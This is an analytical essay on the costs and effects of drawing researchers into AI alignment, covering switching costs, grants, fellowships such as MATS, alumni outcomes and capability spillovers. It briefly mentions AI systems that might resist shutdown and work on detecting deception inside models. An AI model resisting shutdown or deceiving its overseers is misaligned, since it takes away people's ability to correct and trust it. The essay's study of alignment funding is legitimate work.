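These papers came out too soon after ChatGPT for new targeted grants to explain many of them. Machine learning researchers can therefore change topic quickly without such grants, but their switching costs may still be high. The rewards for switching had risen sharply, since it offered recognition, job prospects and the use of a powerful new tool, and these could outweigh even high switching costs. Biomedical researchers took up COVID-19 just as suddenly in 2020, although they had largely ignored the NIH's calls. Researchers in both fields evidently change topic quickly when they have a strong enough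 reason, but a grant of ordinary size may not be enough.

A change of topic is easily confused with a change of publication venue. *The Future of NLP May Not Be at NLP Conferences* (Jurgens, 2026) followed 4,181 researchers who had published mainly on NLP in 2015–2020. They published about 4% of their papers at general machine learning conferences in 2015 and about 31% in 2025. The shift was about as large among veterans as among early-career researchers, which is surprising if older researchers are much more resistant to change.

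But a researcher can send the same paper to a general machine learning conference or a specialist NLP conference. Jurgens therefore separated changes in what people studied from changes in where they published work on a given topic. Changes in where they published accounted for 58% of the growth at the general conferences. The decline at the specialist conferences came mainly from changes in topic.

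Jurgens also compared each researcher's mix of subjects before and after 2020. On a scale where 1 means an identical mix, the typical score was about 0.95, both for researchers who had moved away from NLP conferences and for those who had stayed. These scores could hide changes in topic, because the subject labels were so broad that about 74% of the papers fell under "Artificial Intelligence". When Jurgens sorted the papers into 50 narrower groups, researchers who had changed conferences had also changed topics noticeably more than those who had stayed. The study excludes anyone who stopped publishing on NLP after 2020, and therefore the researchers who moved furthest.

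Recognition may explain part of the shift. Papers at general machine learning conferences received 75–118% more citations than similar papers at NLP conferences. The higher figure comes from comparing papers by the same author, so famous authors' preference for general conferences doesn't fully explain the gap. Authors may still send their best work to general conferences, and Jurgens doesn't claim that the choice of conference causes the extra citations.

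Some evidence suggests that researchers have moved towards alignment. *LLLMs* (2025) tracks papers on the limitations of language models, such as bias and faulty reasoning. Each topic's share of these papers fluctuated until the second quarter of 2023, then either levelled off or grew steadily. Bias and fairness lost share after that, while the papers on arXiv shifted towards topics including security risks and alignment. The early fluctuations may not mean much, because most topics had fewer than 100 papers on arXiv before that quarter. A paper classified under alignment could also be about making a chatbot more helpful, which companies would pay for anyway.

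### Language models in grant proposals

Language models could also make it easier for researchers in any field to change topic, by summarising unfamiliar literature or helping to draft proposals. Qian, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *The Rise of Large Language Models and the Direction and Impact*, found a pattern that gives some reason to doubt this. They collected proposals that researchers at two large US universities had sent to the NSF and the NIH, along with the public summaries of all the grants the two agencies awarded. They used word choice to estimate how much of each summary a language model had modified.

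They then measured how closely each summary resembled the work that the same agency had funded the year before. The same investigator's projects tended to be closer to recently funded work when the investigator relied more on a language model. When all of an agency's awards are ranked from least to most distinctive, going from fairly low to fairly high use of language models was associated with a fall of about 5 percentiles at the NSF and about 4 at the NIH.

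Language models could have made the wording of the summaries more alike without affecting the research. To check, Qian and colleagues had a model rewrite summaries from 2021, before such tools were common. The rewritten versions were almost exactly as distinctive as the originals, which suggests that the content of the later projects had changed too. This doesn't show that language models caused the change, because an investigator in a hurry might choose a safe idea and also ask a model to write it up.

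The study is only indirect evidence about switching costs, because it compares proposals with what the agency had funded rather than with the investigator's own earlier work. A scientist could move closer to the agency's usual topics by moving away from her own. But if language models do shift proposals towards recently funded work, they will help established topics more than neglected ones. NIH proposals written with more use of language models were also about 4 percentage points more likely to be funded, so applicants there have little reason to resist this shift. At the NSF, which funds much of US academic computer science, language model use had no clear link with success.

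### What machine learning researchers say

Few studies have asked machine learning researchers directly whether they would work on alignment. In February and March 2022, Vael Gates, then a postdoc at Stanford, interviewed 97 AI researchers for 40 to 60 minutes each. Nearly all had submitted papers to one of two leading machine learning conferences the year before. Gates presented arguments that advanced AI systems might not do what their designers intended and might resist being shut off, then asked some of the researchers whether they would work on the problem.

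Of the 55 who gave an answer, 13 were potentially interested. Almost all of these said they would first need to learn more, or would need a specific research question or some incentive. Others said they had different priorities or that the problem wasn't theirs to solve. *Predicting researcher interest in AI alignment* (Gates, 2023) concluded that researchers wanted projects close to their current interests and skills, not a "complete research upheaval". NIH scientists similarly responded mainly to calls that resembled their earlier work. This similarity is perhaps the best reason to expect topic distance to matter in machine learning too, even though researchers there have no laboratories to re-equip.

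Researchers who accepted the arguments tended to have stronger citation records than those who rejected them, but willingness to work on alignment didn't vary with citation record. Academics were somewhat more willing than people in industry, perhaps because they had more freedom to choose what to work on.

Five to six months later, Gates wrote to 86 of the researchers and 82 replied. About half said the interview had a lasting effect on their beliefs, and 15% said it had led them to do something new at work. None of that 15% had expressed interest in alignment research during the interview. The numbers are small, but they suggest that what people say in a single conversation is a poor basis for choosing recruits.

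Gates has also said that the low response rate biased the sample towards friendly respondents. The invitation didn't mention AI safety, so it probably didn't attract many people who already cared about the subject. A more serious limitation is that the interviews took place before ChatGPT was released, when only 41% of participants had heard of AI alignment.

The surveys by AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, are larger and more recent, but they mostly collect predictions. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news article, describes the newest one, run in December 2024 and published in September 2026. The group invited 19,874 people who had published at leading AI conferences or in a leading journal in 2023. About 10% replied, and the analysis covers 1,580 of them.

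In the newest survey, the median respondent gave a 10% chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly severe and permanent loss of human power, and about a quarter gave a chance of 25% or more. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reported a median of 5% from the 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers.

The typical respondent also gave a 50% chance that machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2042, five years earlier than in the 2023 survey. Gates had found that researchers who expected advanced AI sooner were more interested in alignment research, so recruiting for it may have become easier since 2022. But such answers depend heavily on wording. Asked instead when it would be possible to automate every occupation, respondents gave 2098.

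These results are better evidence of concern than of willingness to move. A researcher who sees a 10% chance of catastrophe may think others are better placed to prevent it, or may not know of a project she could start. According to Portfolio, the survey probably also under-represents researchers at the leading AI companies, because those companies now publish less at the conferences AI Impacts used to compile its list.

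### Applying the NIH estimate to machine learning

Suppose a university machine learning researcher has a $300,000 grant for three years, the median at large US universities. Myers's NIH estimates imply that a scientist needs four times as much expected funding to accept a topic one standard deviation further from earlier work. If every grant is certain, this researcher would need $1.2 million, of which $900,000 is compensation for the move. The total cost to a funder is then

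total = $300,000 + m × $900,000 + 3 × g

where m is the switching cost in machine learning as a fraction of the cost in biomedicine, and g is the yearly pay she would give up by not working for a company. The funder makes up this pay directly, as salary, since research grants are a poor way to match it. The table uses two pay gaps from the US Census data described earlier: $65,000, the average gap for men, and $1.5 million, the gap between the top 1% in industry and the top 1% in universities. The values of m are invented.

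| Switching cost compared with biomedicine | No pay to make up | $65,000 a year | $1.5 million a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same | $1.2 million | $1.395 million | $5.7 million |
| Half | $750,000 | $945,000 | $5.25 million |
| A tenth | $390,000 | $585,000 | $4.89 million |

The calculation illustrates how sensitive the answer is to its assumptions. It does not forecast what it would cost to move anyone.

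Reducing the switching cost to a tenth cuts the total cost by about two-thirds for a professor who isn't considering industry, but by only 14% for one of the best-paid researchers in industry, because nearly all the money for that researcher goes on salary. A funder might therefore do well to offer the professor training and ready-made code, but these would do little to reduce the cost of hiring the industry researcher.

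It is also unclear whether Myers's ratio or his dollar amount would apply to machine learning. The fourfold increase came to roughly an extra $1 million a year for NIH scientists, whose grants are larger than the one in this example. If machine learning researchers needed the same extra amount, the $1.2 million in the first row would become $3.3 million. A funder could narrow the range by offering similar researchers randomly chosen amounts for the same alignment project and seeing who accepted.

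## What fellowships, grants and salaries have done for alignment research

Nobody seems to have run an experiment on whether funding draws researchers into alignment, but funders already pay for alignment research through fellowships, grants and salaried posts. A fellowship makes it easier to switch into the field by paying someone to learn the subject under a mentor. Grants mostly help researchers who already have a position and a research question. A salary makes up for income the researcher could have earned elsewhere.

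### Fellowships

The best-known technical fellowship is MATS, which places about 120 fellows with about 100 mentors in each round. The fellows do research full-time for 12 weeks, and MATS offers an extension of 6–12 months.

The Anthropic Fellows Program lasts four months. According to the University of Chicago's *Anthropic Fellows Program*, fellows get mentoring from Anthropic's researchers but experiment mainly with open-source models and public services. OpenAI's Safety Fellowship runs from September 2026 to February 2027. Help Net Security's *OpenAI opens applications for an external AI safety research fellowship* reports that fellows receive a stipend, computing support and mentoring, but no access to OpenAI's internal systems. Each fellow must produce something substantial, such as a paper or a dataset.

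The table compares five programmes. The terms for MATS, Astra and LASR Labs come from Larkin's (2026) directory, *AI Research & AI Safety Programs Map*. The terms for the other two come from Anthropic and from Pivotal's announcement, *9 weeks of mentored AI safety research in London*.

| Programme | Length | Stipend | Roughly, per week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic Fellows (US) | 4 months | $3,850 a week | $3,850 |
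| Astra, Berkeley | 5 months | $8,400 a month | $1,940 |
| MATS | 12 weeks | $1,250 a week | $1,250 |
| LASR Labs, London | 13 weeks | £15,000 in total | £1,150 |
| Pivotal, London | 9 weeks | £6,000–8,000 in total | £670–890 |

Some programmes also cover housing or meals, and most pay for compute. MATS provides $2,000 a week for compute and Anthropic about $15,000 a month. Stipend and compute together therefore cost about $39,000 for a 12-week MATS place and $125,000 for a four-month Anthropic place. The $4 million that Myers estimated for moving one NIH scientist to a different topic would pay for roughly 100 MATS places or 32 Anthropic places, not counting housing, staff and mentors' time.

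The stipend pays for time to learn, and the compute takes the place of equipment. The mentor supplies a research question, contacts and eventually a reference, which a newcomer would find hard to buy. In a 2025 MATS survey, 32 alumni said the programme had improved their skills, 30 said it had strengthened their CV, 24 said they had benefited from the people they met, and 21 said a mentor's reference had helped them. These are their own opinions, but they suggest that much of the difficulty of entering alignment is becoming known to the people who hire.

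Even with a stipend, a fellow usually has to give up a job or take leave from it, and often has to move to another city, with no guarantee of work at the end. A stipend of $15,000 over three months may suit someone who has just finished a degree, but it is less attractive to a professor who runs a research group.

### Grants

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, runs the Alignment Project with money from public agencies, foundations and companies. Computer Weekly's *UK AI alignment project gets OpenAI and Microsoft boost* reports that £27 million was available for about 60 projects, an average of about £450,000 each. The backers include OpenAI, Microsoft, Anthropic and Schmidt Sciences, a philanthropic organisation.

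The institute's scientists also mentor grant holders, who get access to computing power. This makes the project look more like ARPA-E than an ordinary NIH call. A mathematician with a permanent post could use the grant to hire a postdoc and ask the mentor which parts of her theory might matter for AI. It is not yet clear whether many people from outside the field will move into alignment research this way, because most of the projects are too recent and the number of projects shows only how widely the institute has spread the money.

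Open Philanthropy, a large US philanthropic funder now called Coefficient Giving, has offered grants for specific topics in alignment research. One topic was how to find inputs that make a language model misbehave. Applicants for this topic had to study cases in which the model competently pursues an undesirable goal, not cases in which it misunderstands or makes something up.

That condition makes relabelling harder, since a researcher couldn't submit an ordinary study of chatbot errors under a new title. A detailed list of topics also shows newcomers which questions specialists consider open, which makes the field a little easier to learn. But the list helps only people who agree with the funder about which questions matter.

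### Salaries

Because few people can plan a career around three-month stipends, MATS also offers a salaried residency of 6–24 months for researchers with their own long-term agenda. According to Larkin, the residency pays $155,000–285,000 a year and takes up to 30 residents a year.

In today's dollars, the averages given earlier for male AI researchers are about $128,000 in universities and $217,000 in industry. The residency pays more than a typical university job and about as much as a typical industry one, although AI pay has probably risen faster than prices since those figures were collected. It pays less than the best-paid 1% earn in industry.

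Professors who take up alignment normally keep their salary, and companies have to pay alignment researchers about as much as other machine learning researchers or lose them to other teams and rivals. The pay gap is therefore mainly between types of employer, and a funder outside industry has to decide how much of it to close. At $220,000 a year, the middle of the residency's range, $4 million would pay for about 18 person-years of work.

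A researcher on a residency of two years at most will have to look for another post when it ends. Someone leaving a permanent job might reasonably ask for more than her old salary to take that risk.

### Who applies and who gets in

About 2,200 people applied for the summer 2026 round of MATS, according to an internal analysis by MATS (2026). Around 600 reached the last stage and about 120 received offers, an acceptance rate of 5–6%. Larkin cites a May 2026 estimate that puts acceptance rates at 3–10% for selective full-time programmes, about 20% for part-time remote ones, and near 1.6% for the Anthropic Fellows Program, which had more than 2,000 applications.

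These figures overstate how many people want to enter the field, because the same person can apply to several programmes and try again the next year. In MATS's *Do returning applicants do better than first-timers?*, 569 of the 2,200 applicants (26%) said they had applied before. Still, MATS doesn't need a larger stipend to fill its places. Many applicants seem to want to work on alignment already and to be waiting for funding, much as with the funding threshold described earlier.

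It's harder to say how many of the applicants MATS turned away would have become good researchers. Information from the application explained only 8–34% of the variation in mentors' later ratings of fellows, depending on the round. Scores on a timed coding test helped predict who got in but had almost no relation to mentors' ratings. These relationships are weak partly because mentors rated only people who had been good enough to get in, and the differences among them are small. Even so, MATS has probably rejected some people who would have done as well as those it accepted.

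The scoring also favours applicants who are already close to the subject. For its empirical track, MATS used the formula

score = 0.50 × research skills + 0.35 × technical skills + 0.15 × soft skills

It then multiplied the research score by 1 for experience directly relevant to the projects the applicant chose, by 0.85 for adjacent experience and by 0.60 for distant experience. Suppose three applicants each have 8 out of 10 on everything before this adjustment. The applicant with direct experience gets an overall score of 8.0, the one with adjacent experience gets 7.4, and the one with distant experience gets 6.4. Even if the last applicant's research score were 10 before the adjustment, her overall score would be only 7.0.

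This may be sensible for a 12-week programme, given the pivot penalty. But it means MATS selects people who are already a small topic distance from alignment, so its results are little evidence of what it would take to bring in, say, an expert on image compression.

### What alumni do afterwards

Most of the outcome figures come from the programmes themselves.

| Reported outcome | Who measured it | Who may be missing |
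|---|---|---|
| 78% of MATS alumni doing alignment work (2024) | MATS, by survey | Alumni who didn't reply |
| About 80% of alumni of nine fellowships working in AI safety | An independent researcher, from LinkedIn | Alumni who don't list the fellowship |
| Over 80% of one group of Anthropic fellows produced papers | Anthropic | Other groups of fellows |
| Over 40% of the first Anthropic fellows joined the company | Anthropic | Later groups |
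| About 70% of recent Pivotal fellows continued on funded extensions | Pivotal | Earlier groups |

The first row comes from *MATS Alumni Impact Analysis*, in which 49% of respondents said they were working or interning on alignment or control, and 29% said they were doing alignment research independently. The second group includes people with no employer, so the 29% figure isn't evidence of lasting work.

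*Where do AI safety fellows go?* uses the profiles of 647 people from technical research and policy fellowships and reports that 80% work in AI safety, based on a quick, subjective judgement of who counts. The profiles cover perhaps a third to a half of all alumni, and people who have left the field have less reason to list the fellowship. Under the extreme assumption that none of the missing alumni still work in AI safety, the true share would be only 27–40%.

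The unofficial guide *Anthropic Fellows Program 2026* gives the figure for fellows hired by the company. Anthropic might have hired some of them anyway, with the fellowship serving as a four-month job interview. That could still be useful, since it lets the company take a chance on people without the usual credentials. The fellows' papers need similar caution, because the programme admits people who can do research and asks them to aim for a public output, so most should produce one. The programme's effect on research depends on how many papers the fellows would have written elsewhere, and on which topics.

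MATS treats its later survey as an upper bound on the programme's effect, because alumni who are successful and still involved are more likely to answer. Even a complete survey would be misleading, because none of these figures comes with an estimate of what the same people would have done without the programme.

If 80% of fellows work on alignment three years later but 60% would have done so anyway, the programme has added 20 researchers for every 100 fellows. At $39,000 a place for stipends and compute, each added researcher costs $195,000, four times the cost per fellow who works on alignment. If 75% would have entered anyway, the cost rises to $780,000. Choosing more committed applicants therefore improves the alumni figures but reduces the programme's effect.

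Many applicants seem committed. A quarter had applied before, and a reference from someone at an AI safety organisation was the type most strongly linked to selection at MATS. However, only 12.4% of the alumni found on LinkedIn listed an earlier fellowship of this kind, though some may have left shorter courses off their profiles.

A programme can also have effects that the share of its alumni working in alignment does not capture. One MATS alumnus said that Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deceptive behaviour, would not exist without the programme. Founders are not neutral judges of what made their organisation possible, but they are better placed than anyone else to judge it. If the claim is right, this one outcome may have created more alignment jobs than dozens of other fellowships.

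*AI Safety Ecosystem Research notes* describes a project for MATS in spring 2026 to count the staff and spending of every AI safety organisation, mostly from public information. A second count would show how fast the field was growing, but not how much of that growth was due to funding. Some would come from public interest in ChatGPT and its successors, and some from organisations that had started to describe existing work as safety.

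### Comparing people on either side of the cut-off

A programme could estimate its effect much more accurately by tracking the applicants it narrowly rejected. *Marginal Returns to Public Universities* (2025) used this approach for all 35 public universities in Texas, comparing students whose test scores were just high enough for admission with students who narrowly missed. The two groups should have had similar ability and ambition, so later differences are probably due to admission. Those who got in were 12 percentage points more likely to complete a bachelor's degree and eventually earned 8% more.

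The score needed to reach the last stage at MATS would be a poor choice of cut-off, because mentors almost never picked anyone near the bottom of the 600 people who got that far. An applicant just above the line therefore had hardly more chance of a place than one just below it. MATS's *Did the special-advance pathways add value?* also shows that some people advanced from below the line on a separate recommendation. Mentors ranked about 11% of one such group, compared with about 19% of those who advanced in the normal way.

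A better place to look is the end of each mentor's ranked list, between the last person to get an offer and the first on the waiting list. In summer 2026, 63 people were on waiting lists. Some of them will have got a place when others declined, and others will have joined a different fellowship. The comparison has to allow for this:

effect of a fellowship = (share in alignment above − share in alignment below) ÷ (share who did a fellowship above − share who did one below)

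Suppose 75% of the people just above the line work on alignment three years later, and 63% of those just below it do. If 90% of the first group and 30% of the second did a fellowship somewhere, the effect of a fellowship is the 12-point difference in alignment work divided by the 60-point difference in fellowships (0.12 ÷ 0.60), or 20 percentage points.

One round of MATS would be too small to show an effect of this size. With 60 people on each side of the admissions cutoff, the 12-point gap would have a margin of error of about 16 points. MATS would have to combine several rounds and trace the applicants it rejected. They have little reason to answer its emails, but it could use public records of jobs and papers instead.

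The method also measures the effect only on applicants near the admission cutoff. The strongest applicants may have been certain to enter alignment anyway, or they may have gained the most from a good mentor. But a funder deciding whether to add 20 more places needs to know the effect on applicants near the cutoff.

A more serious problem is that fellows and rejected applicants compete for the same jobs. For example, suppose there are 60 alignment jobs and 100 applicants on each side of the cutoff, and that 30 from each side would have got jobs without the programme. With the fellowship, 40 applicants from above the cutoff get jobs and 20 from below do. Comparing the two groups shows a gap of 20 percentage points, even though the number of alignment researchers hasn't changed. The fellowship may still have given employers better-trained staff.

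### Which topics the money favours

Fellows mostly choose from projects that mentors have proposed. Garg's December 2026 analysis, *AI safety research landscape through the lens of fellowships*, treats each project as a bet on what the next researchers should learn. He collected the projects and mentors offered by MATS, SPAR, Pivotal and AI Safety Camp and labelled them by theme.

The 137 projects that SPAR listed for spring 2026 vary widely. In one, participants look for internal signs of deception in a model so that they can stop the model before it acts. Another compares the rules for companies that make DNA to order with those for explosives and drug precursors, which is useful safety work but not alignment research. A funder who specifically wants alignment research should therefore be careful with totals for "AI safety".

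Within technical research, the programmes favour experiments on existing models. Anthropic asks its fellows for an empirical project, and OpenAI prefers empirically grounded work. MATS has a theory track as well as empirical projects, which it groups into interpretability (the study of models' internal computations), evaluations of what models can do, and methods for overseeing and controlling them.

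The length of the programmes probably encourages this. In 12 weeks, a fellow can run a series of experiments on an open-weight model but is unlikely to work out a new theory of what it means for a system to have aims. Experiments also give mentors something to check each week. If the theoretical questions turn out to matter more, a field that recruits mainly through short fellowships may have few people able to answer them. MATS's longer residency is one way to correct this.

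Project counts are only a rough guide to where the money goes. SPAR is part-time and remote, while a MATS place costs tens of thousands of dollars, so a topic with many SPAR projects may receive less money than one with a few MATS mentors. The mix of topics also doesn't show that money caused it, because mentors may be offering the work they would have done without any fellows.

### What is scarce

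People in the field disagree about what holds it back. In *The Big Nonprofits Post 2025*, Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer who has advised the Survival and Flourishing Fund on its grants, recalls struggling to find worthy applications in 2021. By 2024 there were plenty, and in 2025 many good organisations were outgrowing the fund's ability to support them. By his account, money has become scarce because the supply of good projects has grown faster than funding.

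That may not last, because *AI Safety Ecosystem Research notes* refers to an "incoming flood of 2026 funding". If the money arrives, the next obstacle will matter more.

In its selection analysis, MATS reports that mentors' average ratings of fellows barely changed over four rounds, even though the selection process did. MATS concludes that the quality of its applicants limits the results more than the way it scores them. But the mentors might have graded fellows relative to others in the same round, which would keep the average steady whether or not the fellows improved.

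Others say the field has trained too many researchers relative to people in other roles. *AI Safety's talent pipeline is over-optimised* claims there is "broad consensus" that research isn't the most neglected career in AI safety, although almost all entry programmes are for researchers. An organisation with money and ten good researchers may still be unable to grow if it has nobody to manage them.

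A shortage of jobs would lead people to move from one temporary position to another. *Where do AI safety fellows go?* reports that 11.1% of alumni did another fellowship afterwards and describes this as inefficient. One reader compared it to students doing several internships before they graduate. Another wondered whether some repeat fellows mainly need money, in which case a grant would serve them better than a second mentor.

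Good research questions may be scarce as well. Some machine learning researchers Gates interviewed wanted a specific question first. Mia Glaese, OpenAI's vice-president of research, argued for independent teams "testing different assumptions and approaches", which suggests she thinks the field doesn't yet know which approach is right.

These views can all be partly right, because a programme needs every one of these things at once. As a rough approximation,

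new researchers = the smallest of (funded places, places mentors can supervise, jobs)

Suppose, to use invented numbers, that a funder can pay for 240 fellows a year, mentors can supervise 120, and employers have 80 openings. The field gains 80 researchers. Doubling the stipend budget would add nobody, while paying for 40 more jobs would add 40 people.

The acceptance rates make a shortage of willing people unlikely, at least among newcomers. The number of mentors seems to be a tighter limit. MATS has about 1.2 fellows for each mentor, so doubling its size would take around 100 more mentors unless each accepted more fellows. Many mentors work at companies that already pay them well, so a higher fee might not buy much of their time. There is weaker evidence on whether jobs are scarce. If 80% of alumni work in AI safety, getting a job after a fellowship can't be very hard, but that figure leaves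 out too many people to be sure.

### Newcomers or established researchers

A shortage of mentors would strengthen the case for recruiting established researchers. If switching costs in machine learning match those in biomedicine, persuading a professor to switch to alignment research would cost $1.2 million, as estimated in the previous section. If she then trained two students a year for ten years, that would come to $60,000 per student, before stipends, and the funder would also get her research. She can already judge whether a question is worth asking, a skill that takes longer to learn than running experiments.

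Most fellowships would not attract her, because they require several months of full-time work on somebody else's project. Some newer programmes are more suitable. Larkin lists an Anthropic residency of six weeks to six months for established technical leaders, and M3, a paid fellowship for senior security professionals. A university could also use an Alignment Project grant to give a professor time away from teaching.

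Newcomers cost less and can start sooner. Nanda says in *Neel Nanda MATS Applications Open (Due Aug 29)* that his typical fellow publishes at least one paper as joint first author at a leading machine learning venue. His fellows have ranged from undergraduates with no experience of interpretability to professors. He selects them after applicants spend about 12 hours on a real research problem, which may be a better test than their CV. But he is describing his own fellows, and a mentor who attracts many strong applicants should expect good results.

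The newcomers' early papers also depend on their mentors for research questions. A fellow can do useful work within weeks because her mentor knows what to try, but she may struggle when she has to choose a problem herself. A field with 500 such people and ten experienced researchers could produce many similar papers. It would be better to recruit both newcomers and experienced researchers, with more money for the experienced ones as long as mentors remain scarce.

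### When trained people leave for capability work

Critics worry that fellowships also train people to make AI systems more capable. A fellow who learns to fine-tune models and find faults in them has skills that any AI company would want. According to Business Today's *Anthropic AI Safety Fellowship 2026* (2026), Anthropic's programme now includes reinforcement learning and machine learning systems, both of which companies use to build better products.

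In MATS's 2024 survey, only 1.4% of respondents, about one person, said they were working on capabilities. The true share is probably higher, because people who had left for such work might well have ignored a survey from an alignment programme. The answers also depend on how people describe their jobs. Someone on a company's safety team may describe their work as safety even if making the company's models easier to control also makes them easier to sell.

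The effect on balance can be written as

net benefit = s − k × c

where s is the number of alignment researchers the programme adds, c is the number of capability researchers it adds, and k is the harm done by one capability researcher relative to the good done by one alignment researcher. If 100 fellowships add 20 people to alignment and 5 to capabilities, the programme does more good than harm as long as k is below 4.

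Defenders of the programmes have good reason to think k is small, because the capability field is much larger. One more person among 10,000 makes less difference than one more among 1,000. This reasoning fails if a former fellow brings an unusually valuable idea, such as a method for making models obey instructions that also makes them far more useful. It also fails if alignment research takes many years and faster progress in capabilities leaves less time for it.

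Like s, c depends on what people would have done otherwise. If a machine learning graduate does a fellowship and then joins a product team she would have joined anyway, the fellowship hasn't added to capability research. If it delayed her joining by a year, it slightly reduced capability work. A programme could follow the people it narrowly rejected, count how many went into capability jobs, and subtract that from the number of fellows who did.
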